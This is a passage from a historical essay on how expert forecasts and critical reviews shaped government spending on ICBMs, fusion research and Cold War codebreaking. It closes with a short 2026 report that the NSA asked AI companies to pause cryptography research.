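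There is good evidence of the attachment Beard describes. When a Convair official went to Washington in 1947 to defend the MX-774, some Air Force leaders told him that aircraft without cockpits did not belong in the Air Force. In December 1950 RAND reported that long-range missiles had become technically feasible, but some officers dismissed its conclusions as "highly theoretical". Atlas did not receive priority for another three years. Neufeld records that Partridge, who had been pessimistic in 1947, later warned that "old fogies" would insist on sticking with aircraft.

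The Soviet Union's experience suggests that pilots were not the main obstacle to the ICBM. The Soviet army's artillery branch controlled ballistic missiles and had no bombers to protect, yet the Soviet Union did not approve its first ICBM, the R-7, until 20 May 1954, six days after Atlas received the US Air Force's top priority. Stalin, who died in March 1953, had cared more about nuclear weapons and bombers, and between 1947 and 1949 Soviet missiles received about a seventh of what nuclear weapons did. A Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 got the leadership interested in an ICBM. Beard, who wrote before the Soviet records were open, believed that the Soviet ICBM programme had begun in 1946.

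The R-7 also weakens part of Gainor's case. In late 1953 the physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would weigh five or six tons. He based the figure on a design that later failed, but the rocket designer Sergei Korolev had to enlarge the R-7 to carry a bomb that heavy. The enlarged rocket flew in August 1957, only three years after approval. So American engineers could probably have built a rocket for the 8,000-pound warhead of 1951 if the government had paid for one.

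An earlier American ICBM like the Soviet R-7 would not have been a good weapon. The R-7 was hard to assemble and fuel, and needed such huge launch pads that the Soviet Union built only six. An American version would also have been inaccurate, with a warhead about a fiftieth as powerful as the one planned in 1954. Beard is probably right that the United States could have flown an ICBM a few years sooner, and Gainor is probably right that it would have gained little.

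In 1958 Curtis LeMay, the bomber general most hostile to Atlas, came to support the Minuteman, a smaller missile whose solid fuel allowed crews to launch it immediately. This change also fits Gainor's account, as LeMay seems to have objected to bad missiles at least as much as to missiles in general.

### The missile gap

The R-7 was a poor weapon but a superb space launcher, because it had been built to lift a bomb as heavy as Sakharov had mistakenly estimated. On 4 October 1957 it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, which led many Americans to conclude that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

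Five weeks later the National Security Council received the Gaither report, named after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the study grew out of an April request for advice on fallout shelters and other civil defence, and more than ninety people took part. The panel went well beyond shelters, warning in the text reprinted as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to attack American bomber bases that were "almost completely vulnerable". When the government declassified the report, Gwertzman reported in *1957 Study Released by U.S.* that it recommended spending $19 billion more on weapons and $25 billion on civil defence over five years.

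Eisenhower did not adopt the shelter programme the panel recommended. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion extra, mainly for missiles, warning radar and the dispersal of bombers. The panel had recommended an average of $3.8 billion a year for weapons.

Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies were predicting a large Soviet missile force.

| When | American estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
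|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | Four launchers at the Plesetsk base, plus two pads at the test range |

The early estimates described what Soviet factories could produce if the government ordered it, not missiles anyone had seen. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", when his government was actually waiting for a more practical missile than the R-7. Soviet secrecy hid this until August 1960, when an American satellite began returning photographs that covered far more territory than spy planes had.

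Eisenhower kept the photographs secret, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that autumn on the "missile gap". In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no sign of one. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

The United States spent about $17 billion on Atlas, Titan (a second ICBM) and Minuteman between 1951 and 1964, most of it after Sputnik. The supposed missile gap cannot explain all of this spending, since Atlas, Titan and the Navy's submarine missile had all started before Sputnik. But exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile strength made the programmes larger and faster. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had 179 warheads on ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 20. American officials had known for a year by then that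 they were ahead, but they went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen.

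## Why has fusion energy kept and lost state support through seventy years of missed forecasts?

The United States has funded research on fusion power since 1951, but no country has a fusion power plant yet. Officials have given Congress at least half a dozen dates for one. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) shows that funding followed those forecasts only loosely. Adjusted for inflation, spending rose more than sixfold between 1972 and 1977, then fell by more than two-thirds by 2000. Worry about energy supplies explains more of these changes than what physicists said.

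### What a reactor must achieve

Most reactor designs would fuse deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen used in the hydrogen bomb, slowly enough to collect the heat. The fuel must be heated to about 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. No solid wall can hold it, so most designs confine it with magnetic fields.

A plasma must also be dense enough and keep its heat for long enough. Suppose it contains n nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T, and that its heat leaks away over a time τ, the confinement time. Each cubic metre produces fusion power of ¼n²rE, where r measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy from each fusion. It loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ, with T in units of energy. The two are equal when

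n × τ = 12T / (r × E).

This is a simple form of the Lawson criterion. For deuterium and tritium at 100 million degrees, the required n × τ is a little under 10²⁰. A plasma 250,000 times thinner than air would meet the condition if it held its heat for nearly a second. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, stress that many other factors also determine whether a commercial plant is possible.

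Physicists measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Breakeven is Q = 1, and a working reactor needs more than 10. About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma, and neutrons carry off the rest. At Q = 10, fusion therefore supplies twice as much heat to the plasma as the external heaters do. At Q = 0.6, roughly the highest any magnetic machine had reached by 2000, it supplies about an eighth as much as the heaters.

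### Two false results and a true one

In March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist working for him, had produced controlled fusion. Other scientists soon dismissed the claim. According to *Proyecto Huemul*, an article by the international fusion project ITER, Argentina later jailed Richter for misleading Perón. But the news led Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, to think about how magnets might hold a hot plasma. He took his ideas to the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May and, according to Hammett (2024), received $50,000 for a year's work starting on 1 July. The false claim had helped start American fusion research, although the government was paying only for a study.

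In January 1958, Britain announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, was giving off about as many neutrons as fusion should produce. John Cockcroft, who ran British nuclear research, first told the press that nobody had proved the neutrons came from hot fuel. When reporters pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain", according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. Days later a member of Parliament, quoted in Hansard (1958), asked for a simple account of "the successful experiment at Harwell". By May the physicists had found that most of the neutrons came from a small share of the nuclei, which electric fields in the plasma had sped up. The rest of the plasma was too cold, and Harwell withdrew the claim.

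The ZETA retraction had no visible effect on whether the British government funded fusion. Britain cancelled ZETA's planned successor but went on to build a fusion laboratory at Culham. The laboratory opened officially in 1965 and had built more than 30 experiments by 1983, according to UKAEA's *Our history*.

The embarrassment did make physicists warier of good news. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported temperatures of about 10 million degrees in the T-3, a tokamak, which is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma partly with the magnetic field of a current driven through it. Many Western physicists doubted the figures, so the Soviet programme's leader, Lev Artsimovich, invited a British team from Culham to check them. The team shipped several tonnes of laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature from the light scattered by the plasma's electrons, and confirmed the Soviet result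 in 1969. Princeton, home to some of the doubters, converted its main machine into a tokamak within a year, and other laboratories also took up the design.

The British measurement was decisive in changing the direction of research, but at first it had no visible effect on total American spending, which was slightly lower in 1972 than in 1969.

### Oil and the budget

The table gives Rowberg's figures for what Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion.

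| Fiscal year | Millions of 2000 dollars | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 197 | Two years after ZETA |
| 1964 | 122 | Slow progress, cheap energy |
| 1969 | 130 | British team confirms the T-3 result |
| 1972 | 126 | Princeton has a working tokamak |
| 1977 | 815 | After the oil embargo of 1973 |
| 1981 | 727 | Congress has just set a target of 2000 |
| 1990 | 423 | Oil is much cheaper |
| 1995 | 411 | A year after a record for fusion power |
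| 1996 | 263 | Congress is cutting federal spending |
| 2000 | 250 | No target date |

Congress was already complaining in 1971 about slow progress on fusion, which could be the answer to the country's long-range energy problems. After the embargo, it nearly doubled the fusion budget in one year. The tokamak results contributed to the increase by giving Congress a reason to think the money would be useful.

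Forecasts of delay had opposite effects depending on how worried Congress was about energy. In 1974 officials moved their date for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, and a congressional committee responded by authorising more money. Two years later they moved it to 2005–2010. The committee called the delay "unacceptable" but again added funds. In 1984, with the energy crisis over, the Department of Energy said that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. The House appropriations committee was also unhappy, but it proposed cutting the department's request by $64 million. The following year the department asked for much less. In its new plan, the Department of Energy (1985) explained that the old goal of a working reactor by 2000 dated from the energy crisis and that there was now "less urgency".

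The gloomier forecast contributed to the decline, since Congress could see that it might have to pay for another half-century. The biggest single cut owed less to the science. In late 1994 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton set a record by producing more than 10 megawatts of fusion power. The next year a Congress intent on reducing federal spending took about a third off the fusion budget. (Rowberg writes of a 40% reduction, but his own table shows 34%.)

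Being far from commercial use also protected fusion. It did not compete with anything a power company could order, and Congress judged it partly as it judged particle physics, by what scientists were learning. Federal auditors advised Congress that more funding would keep the option open but would not solve the country's near- or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979). President Reagan's first budget cut the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million but raised the fusion request from $396 million to $460 million. His administration wanted companies to pay for developing technologies and the government to pay for basic research.

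### A date for every budget

In July 1976 the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which gave a different date for each level of funding, or "Logic".

| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it runs, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Perhaps never | – |
| II: moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
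| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A faster program was expected to cost less overall, because the government would pay to run its laboratories for fewer years. The exception was the maximum effort, which would cost more because it meant building several expensive machines at once.

Costed estimates of this kind had persuaded governments to pursue the atomic bomb, but the administration chose a slower pace for fusion, with smaller budgets. Congress then set target dates in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 without supplying the money to meet them. The Act called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century" (U.S. Code, 2010). The Department of Energy had called an earlier version of the bill unrealistically ambitious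 (*Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*, Physics Today, 1980). When Carter signed the final version, he cited "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve controlled fusion (Carter, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, 1980).

Spending rose by 8% after inflation in 1982 and then declined. It never returned to its 1977 level that century. The act's optimism had at most a slight effect on the budget.

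### Too little money, or harder physics?

Supporters of fusion often say it is late because governments never paid for it, and the 1976 plan gives them a good case. The plan's Logic III required $15.5 billion between 1978 and 1998. Congress provided about $4.5 billion in the same dollars, or 29%. The programme received three-quarters of the planned amount in the first three years, but less than half by 1982. From 1980 it received less than even Logic II required. In 1986 the government finished a magnetic fusion machine at Livermore in California that had cost about $370 million, and shut it down before it ran any experiments.

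But low budgets do not explain why the machines that governments did build fell short. Congress approved TFTR in 1976 and expected it to demonstrate breakeven, a gain of 1. When Princeton ran it on deuterium and tritium in the 1990s, its gain was about 0.3. By then physicists had discovered that a tokamak plasma holds its heat less well the harder they heat it. The planners of 1976 worked from plasmas at 10 to 20 million degrees, and they warned in their plan that theory predicted a significant change in behaviour above that range. The plan's 1998 date therefore assumed favourable plasma behaviour in conditions nobody had yet produced.

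The planners also seem to have underestimated the engineering, which accounted for 17 of the 21 major problems they listed. They priced the demonstration plant at $1.2 billion, or about $5 billion in today's money. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will cost more than €20 billion and generate no electricity. Its managers do not expect to use deuterium and tritium until 2039. Sharing the work among many countries has added to ITER's cost, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

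Other countries' experience supports the same conclusion. By the late 1990s Europe and Japan both had much larger fusion programmes than the United States, and neither was close to a power plant. This evidence is weaker because neither had funded the full sequence of machines in the American plan.

The low budgets were enough to rule out a reactor by 1998. With the money it asked for, the programme might have built an ignition experiment, in which the plasma largely heats itself, by the 1990s. But it would have faced the problems of confinement and cost that have since delayed ITER, and a demonstration plant by 1998 would still have been very unlikely.

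Doubts about the physics sometimes affected funding directly. In the 1990s American theorists questioned ITER's original design, which helped delay a decision on building it. That uncertainty contributed to Congress's decision to withdraw the United States from the project in 1998. The country rejoined five years later, after the partners had adopted a smaller design.

### Utah pays for cold fusion

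On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. Their evidence was that a pair of electrodes in a jar of heavy water gave off more heat than they could explain. Within about a week, Utah state leaders agreed to seek $5 million for the work. The university's president admitted it could not spend the money right away, but said weeks and months mattered in the race to develop the process, according to Deseret News' *Fletcher will direct U. fusion program*.

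Pons and Fleischmann also asked Congress for $25 million. The energy secretary first asked a panel of the Energy Research Advisory Board to assess their claim. The panel's report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), explained that deuterium fusion that produced one watt of heat by any known reaction would also produce about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second. About half of the reactions should also release a neutron. The two chemists had reported a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed. Most laboratories that repeated the experiment found no extra heat.

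The panel could not disprove every claim, because supporters could always blame a failed experiment on some unknown cause. It advised against any special programme but accepted modest funding for careful experiments. The department followed this advice in 1990, agreeing to consider good proposals in the normal competition for grants.

A workshop convened by the National Science Foundation's engineering division in October 1989 had reached the opposite conclusion, judging the effects to be real, Anderson reported in *Clandestine NSF Panel Warms To Cold Fusion*. Utah still did not get the federal money it had hoped for, and the state's National Cold Fusion Institute closed in June 1991, when its funds ran out. State auditors found that the institute had spent $4.4 million on research and that lawyers at nine firms had received another $1 million, according to the Utah Legislature's *Fusion/Energy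 Council* (1993).

Expert scepticism kept cold fusion from getting a federal programme. Nobody blamed the refusal on a tight budget or a lack of interest in cheap energy, and Utah had shown how a government might act if it believed the claim. That spring's failed experiments may have mattered more than the panel, since they would probably have discouraged Congress even without it.

Checking the cold fusion claim cost much more than Utah spent on it. The Energy Department's laboratories spent about $1 million a month for three or four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, and the panel put the national total at several tens of millions of dollars. That was a reasonable price for a quick answer, given what cold fusion would have been worth. Tokamaks can't be tested as quickly or cheaply, because the decisive experiment takes decades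 and costs billions.

### Ignition, and what governments are promising now

The US government paid for the first fusion experiment to release more energy than it put into its target mainly out of the nuclear weapons budget. The experiment took place at the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which fires 192 lasers at a small target containing a capsule of fuel. This compresses the fuel so much that it needs to hold together for less than a billionth of a second. The facility's managers aimed to reach ignition by 2012 and failed, but the government kept the facility running, partly because weapons scientists needed it to study bombs without testing them.

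On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and fusion released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. By April 2025 the yield had reached 8.6 megajoules. A power plant would have to do far better than this several times a second.

In June 2025 the British government promised £2.5 billion for fusion over five years, including work on STEP, a prototype power plant it wants running by 2040. Livermore's ignition result is unlikely to explain the commitment, because Britain had chosen the 2040 date in 2019, before that result, and STEP is a tokamak, whereas Livermore used lasers. Germany followed in October 2025, promising more than €2 billion up to 2029 and aiming to build the world's first fusion power plant.

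American officials have made bolder claims without asking for more money. In June 2026 the Department of Energy published a roadmap for fusion, and its announcement, *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap*, promised to commercialise fusion on "the most rapid, responsible timeline in history". Yet the administration's budget for 2027 proposed cutting fusion funding by about $40 million (Marshall, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, 2026). In November the department awarded $8.5 million to partnerships between fusion companies and public laboratories or universities, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DOE's Office of Science Announces $8.5 Million for Innovative Fusion Energy* (2026).

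Fusion companies now depend much less on persuading Congress. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, the six-year total is about half of what Congress spent on the first fifty years of magnetic fusion.

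## How did judgments about what ciphers could be broken shape spending on codebreaking?

A cipher scrambles a message according to a secret setting, called the key, which only the sender and the receiver should know. Governments pay codebreakers to read such messages without the key, and they would like to know beforehand whether a cipher can be broken. That is harder to find out than whether a reactor or a rocket will work. The laws of physics stay the same while scientists study them, but a country that suspects someone is reading its messages will change its cipher. Codebreakers therefore hide their successes, often even from the officials who set their budgets. Those officials may have to take the codebreakers' word for what they have achieved and what they could achieve with more money.

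### Naval Enigma

When the Second World War began, hardly anyone at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, expected to read the German navy's messages. The navy used Enigma, a machine that passed each letter through a plugboard and three rotating wheels. Polish mathematicians had broken the German army's version in the 1930s, but the navy's operators had more wheels to choose from and used printed tables to disguise the wheels' starting positions.

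Naval Enigma had about 9 × 10²⁰ possible settings, too many to try, but codebreakers who could guess a stretch of the original text did not have to try them all. A machine called the bombe used the guess to work out the plugboard by logic, which left only 5.9 million combinations of wheels and positions to search. The number of possible settings was therefore a poor guide to whether the cipher was safe. It was safe as long as the codebreakers lacked the tables and good guesses, as they did in 1939.

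Alastair Denniston, who ran Bletchley Park, told Frank Birch, the head of its German naval section, that he did not expect anyone ever to read German naval Enigma messages. According to Hugh Alexander, who later led the naval codebreakers and wrote their internal history, probably only two people disagreed at first. Birch thought the cipher could be broken "because it had to be broken", and the mathematician Alan Turing thought so because it would be so interesting to break.

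Late in 1940, when colleagues objected that more bombes would take too much money, skilled labour and electricity, Birch told them to weigh those difficulties against the value to the country of reading current Enigma messages. This was a fair argument about what an attempt was worth, but it was not evidence that the cipher could be broken. Turing had worked out by the end of 1939 how the Germans used their tables. In the spring and summer of 1941, the Royal Navy captured keys and other documents from German ships, and Bletchley Park began reading the messages regularly. Birch's insistence helped by keeping up the pressure for staff and machines, but much of the success was due to the captures.

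By autumn 1941 Bletchley Park could show results but still could not get enough typists. On 21 October Turing, Alexander and two colleagues wrote directly to Churchill that a shortage of about twenty clerks was delaying the naval keys by at least twelve hours a day. They added that they had found it very hard to convince the responsible officials that their work mattered. Most of those officials could not be told why it did. Churchill could judge the request because he read the decoded messages himself, and he ordered his staff to "make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". The appeal was decisive, though it involved very little money. It combined a costed estimate with proof that the work succeeded, and it reached one of the few people allowed to see that proof.

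In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma with a fourth wheel, which multiplied by 26 the number of wheel positions codebreakers had to search. Bletchley Park could not read the submarines' messages again until December.

### Colossus

The German high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, using a different cipher machine. In 1943 Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office, proposed attacking this cipher with an electronic machine containing about 1,600 valves, the glass tubes used before transistors. Critics at Bletchley Park objected that so many valves would keep failing, and that the war might be over before Flowers finished. Flowers knew from his work on telephone exchanges that valves rarely failed if they were left on.

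Bletchley Park preferred to continue with a simpler machine that was already being built. Flowers built his own machine, Colossus, anyway, at the Post Office's research station in London and with its director's support. Colossus was working by December 1943 and attacked its first real message in February 1944. Bletchley Park quickly asked for more and had ten by the end of the war.

Colossus was built despite the doubts about it because a second institution had the engineers and the money. If Bletchley Park had controlled the only budget, those doubts might have stopped the project. After the war the government dismantled most of the machines and kept them secret until the 1970s, so few people could learn from the critics' mistake before then.

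### An effort like the Manhattan Project

After the war, American codebreakers made some progress against Soviet cipher machines, but William Weisband, who worked in the US Army's codebreaking organisation, told Moscow about it. The Soviet Union then adopted more sophisticated systems, according to *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, a short history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which has run American codebreaking since 1952. Soviet high-grade ciphers, which protected the country's most important messages, became the NSA's hardest problem.

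Outsiders struggled to judge the NSA's progress. When the National Security Council began a review in 1953, the NSA's director, General Ralph Canine, refused to let its members see secret material. According to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history that the agency later declassified, he instead set up his own committee and took four of its seven members from the NSA's scientific advisory board. The committee called for an all-out attack on the new Soviet systems. Burke (2002), in *It Wasn't All Magic*, another declassified history, says the report "wisely" did not dwell on the failures so far.

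A more independent review began in 1954, when President Eisenhower asked the former president Herbert Hoover to look for inefficiency across the government. Hoover gave the intelligence agencies to a subcommittee under General Mark Clark, which interviewed more than 200 people and reported in May 1955. According to Hatch's *DDE & NSA*, the subcommittee found the NSA well run but urged spending equivalent to that of the Manhattan Project "at once". American communications intelligence already cost about $500 million a year, so a programme as expensive as the atomic bomb would have cost more than three years' budget.

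Clark's subcommittee thought the expense would be worthwhile if it led to breaking even some of the Soviet cipher systems. The declassified histories record no estimate by the subcommittee of how likely that was. The Defense Department replied that the NSA was short of qualified people rather than money, and said it had already authorised Canine to bring in the best analysts he could find.

Accounts differ on how the proposal was received. Hatch writes that the NSA and the bodies overseeing it "essentially rejected" the commission's recommendations. Johnson writes that Canine was delighted by the prospect of more money, but wanted the NSA to analyse its chances thoroughly before committing fully. The NSA's short history also describes him as supporting the attack at a slower pace. Johnson's version fits better with the fact that, within about a year, Canine's staff were asking for many millions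 of dollars.

William Jackson, who monitored the NSA for Eisenhower, thought that no analysis could answer in advance whether the effort was hopeless. He argued that only a full-scale attack could settle it safely, and that if the effort did prove hopeless, the government could save the forty-odd million dollars a year it cost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a similar argument for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The argument is weaker for ciphers because a failed attack does not prove that a cipher is unbreakable. An operator's carelessness or a new idea may let codebreakers read it the following year.

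### What the government agreed to buy

In the first half of 1956 Jack Holtwick, an NSA veteran of wartime codebreaking, drew up a plan for a full-scale attack on high-grade Soviet cipher systems, though he could not say when it would succeed. He asked for $17 million for new computers and 900 more people, and for even more money for electronics research and an outside centre modelled on Los Alamos.

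The Defense Department gave general approval to the outside work but withheld money for the NSA's own staff and computers until it saw evidence that they were making progress. That October, Canine told his scientific advisers that the need for intelligence was as great as it had been during the war, and that they had to find another Ultra, the wartime intelligence from Enigma and other ciphers. Birch had made the same argument, but he had worked alongside Turing, who had begun to see a way into the cipher.

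Lightning, the largest of the outside projects, aimed to make computer circuits that ran at a billion pulses a second, a thousand times faster than existing ones. The Defense Department promised $25 million over five years. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and soon to be Eisenhower's science adviser, called the leap "infeasible", and a senior IBM adviser thought the goal unrealistic. Their doubts had no visible effect on the funding. Eisenhower supported the project and let the NSA use his name to recruit researchers.

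Howard Engstrom, the NSA's head of research, predicted that Lightning would lead to a machine fast enough to attack Soviet ciphers by simply trying every possibility. According to Burke, though, one search that the NSA planned in 1957 required about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ tests. A computer that made one test per pulse, at a billion pulses a second, would have needed 20 years, so the designers of the machines for that search had to run many tests in parallel.

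### The Baker Panel

In December 1956 a board of outside advisers suggested that Eisenhower use his prestige to help recruit people to study Soviet high-grade ciphers. In January he ordered the selection of a special panel of scientists, according to a summary filed with *Letter to Gordon Gray from Allen W. Dulles* (1957). The panel's chairman was William Baker, head of research at Bell Laboratories, and its members included Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Most of them knew little about codebreaking. According to Burke, they had to tell the president whether another Ultra was likely or whether the country should rely on spy planes, satellites and covert action.

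On 10 February 1958, Baker told Eisenhower that cipher makers had beaten codebreakers and would probably stay ahead. Johnson quotes the panel's warning that "no national strategy should be based on the hope or expectation" of success, although censors removed the exact description of what the country should not expect. Burke writes more bluntly that Baker did not expect the NSA's existing methods or its machines ever to break the high-grade Soviet systems.

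The panel was not pessimistic about the NSA as a whole. Baker said there was no doubt that the agency had "paid its way". It got most of its useful intelligence by reading simpler ciphers and unenciphered messages, studying who was communicating with whom, and fitting the fragments together. The panel therefore wanted the NSA to:

- move talented people from the high-grade Soviet systems to other work;
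- automate the collection and sorting of messages;
- build small machines for particular tasks, and drop Lightning;
- take over the analysis of radar and other electronic signals.

The Baker committee wanted an independent institute, staffed by leading mathematicians, to take over work on the Soviet ciphers and every other major unsolved system. Baker thought even the best analysts could not concentrate on long-term problems inside an agency that had to produce intelligence every day.

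NSA cryptanalysts considered the panel's verdict too pessimistic. William Friedman, who had led the team that broke Japan's main diplomatic cipher in 1940, threatened to complain to the White House. The cryptanalysts also objected that the institute would separate the people working on difficult ciphers from those working on easier ones. Analysts often break a difficult cipher with clues from an easier one used by the same country. Edward Lansdale, a Defense Department official, made the same point. Others warned that NSA staff would resent losing their most interesting work to better-paid consultants.

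The NSA's staff had an obvious interest in keeping the work, but the experience of breaking Enigma supported their objection. Bletchley Park had based many of its guesses at the text of Enigma messages on weather reports and dockyard signals sent in simpler ciphers.

### How the NSA adapted the advice

Eisenhower approved prompt action on the panel's report. The NSA signed a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that served the Defense Department, and a new codebreaking research division opened at Princeton. The division differed from the institute the panel had described. The NSA let only six of its own mathematicians join, assigned the division abstract problems and withheld material on real targets from it for several years.

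By November 1958, Killian was describing the smaller version as the plan. In a speech at NSA headquarters, he accepted that cipher-makers might now be outpacing codebreakers (Killian 1958, *About NSA*). But he told the staff that the institute should not be separated from their own research, and that its members could study general questions without having to break any particular code.

The NSA took over electronic signals in 1958, as Baker had advised, although the armed services kept control of much of the collection. The agency's short history says that it also adopted "in essence" the advice on moving its own resources. Burke finds much more resistance, at least over the Soviet ciphers and the computers meant to break them, and describes the projects that survived. The table draws on Burke's account, except for Killian's opinion of Lightning, which comes from Hatch.

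| Project | Money | What reviewers thought | What the government did | Position by about 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, very fast circuits | $25 million over five years | Killian called it infeasible, and Baker wanted it dropped | Continued it | Promising research, but no computer at the planned speed |
| Harvest, a large IBM computer | At least $16 million | A panel led by Friedman and a colleague found it far below expectations in 1960 | Continued it, partly because so much had been spent | Delivered in February 1962, with faults in its tape system |
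| Hairline, machines for one Soviet cipher | $20 million for the first three years | The NSA expected to read 11 million words a month | Agreed quickly | Yielding a small share of the messages, with rather low-level information |

Hairline explains much of why the NSA could ignore Baker. Around the end of 1956, NSA analysts working with the British found two kinds of "bust", a lapse that gives codebreakers a way into a cipher. In November 1957 the NSA asked the Defense Department for $20 million. A year earlier, the department had refused to expand the NSA's own attack because it saw no progress. This time the NSA could point to a cipher machine its analysts had reconstructed, and it gave a figure for how much they expected to read.

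This forecast met the department's condition and contributed to the decision to fund the attack on the Soviet ciphers. Burke suspects that the shock of Sputnik, which the Soviet Union had launched in October, also helped the request win approval. The NSA told very few outsiders about Hairline, and according to Burke, Baker was not "told all" about the agency's work. He may have called the problem hopeless without knowing of the best evidence against that judgment.

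He was still closer to the truth than the people who promised 11 million words a month. By 1962 the government had spent more than $100 million on special equipment and research to defeat the Soviet cipher machines, about twenty-five times what the wartime bombes had cost, and had not solved the main problem. The NSA had more success reading the ciphers of many countries outside the Communist bloc, and it was getting useful intelligence about the Soviet Union by the simpler methods Baker had recommended.

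### Why the money kept coming

Clark's call for a new Manhattan Project contributed to the spending by encouraging Holtwick and others to plan on a large scale and giving them a powerful supporter to quote. But the $100 million that followed was only about one-eighteenth of the cost of the atomic bomb. Baker's pessimism contributed to the creation of the Princeton institute and the transfer of electronic signals, but had no visible effect on whether the government kept paying to attack the high-grade ciphers.

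The Cold War is one reason for this spending. Harvest's main computer cost about as much as one B-52 bomber, and the Air Force was buying hundreds of them. Even if Baker was right about the odds, a small chance of reading Soviet plans could justify that cost.

The NSA's other successes also protected its budget despite its failure against the hardest ciphers, because officials were paying for its whole output. In 1957 Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, ordered a separate committee to cap the codebreaking budget. The committee found that the money was scattered across the Defense Department's accounts and that the intelligence was too valuable to cut spending to the level Wilson wanted. In the second volume of the same internal history, Johnson (1995) reports that 59,000 of the 101,900 Americans in intelligence worked in codebreaking and related fields when President Kennedy took office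 in 1961. Half of the NSA's production staff worked on the Soviet Union, although many of them were not attacking its high-grade ciphers.

The government was still asking about those ciphers seven years after Baker had answered. Richard Bissell, who had run the U-2 spy plane project for the CIA, completed an 86-page review of the NSA's work on high-grade systems on 18 February 1965. The Black Vault, a private archive of government documents, obtained a fuller but still partly censored version after a 2019 request. Burke's evidence up to 1962 would have given Bissell little reason for optimism. Yet Johnson writes that the NSA was "on probation" throughout the Eisenhower and Kennedy years and came off it under President Lyndon Johnson, who was in office when Bissell reported.

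Secrecy makes all these verdicts less certain than those on rockets or fusion. The main accounts come from the NSA's own historians, and censors removed many of the passages identifying the Soviet ciphers the agency could read. Evidence of a success that the NSA still hides would make Baker's judgment seem less sound and the spending easier to justify.

### A request to stop

Governments have usually tried to increase codebreaking research, but in early December 2026 the NSA reportedly asked for less of it. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the agency asked the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the design and breaking of ciphers, and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

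In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

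The request came after the companies already had results, so the NSA did not have to rely on a forecast. States have reasons to restrain codebreaking research once it succeeds, because a state that can read other countries' messages gains from keeping the method secret, and every state has its own messages and banks to protect. In the 1950s the NSA could decide which problems outside mathematicians could see, but it had no such control over the two companies, which had found the weaknesses themselves.

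## Did critical reports cause the cuts to AI funding between 1966 and 1974?

Early computer scientists got the idea of machine translation from codebreaking. In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested treating a Russian article as an English one in code, which a computer might decipher. The US government spent millions of dollars on machine translation over the next fifteen years, and its military agencies also paid for most other AI research.

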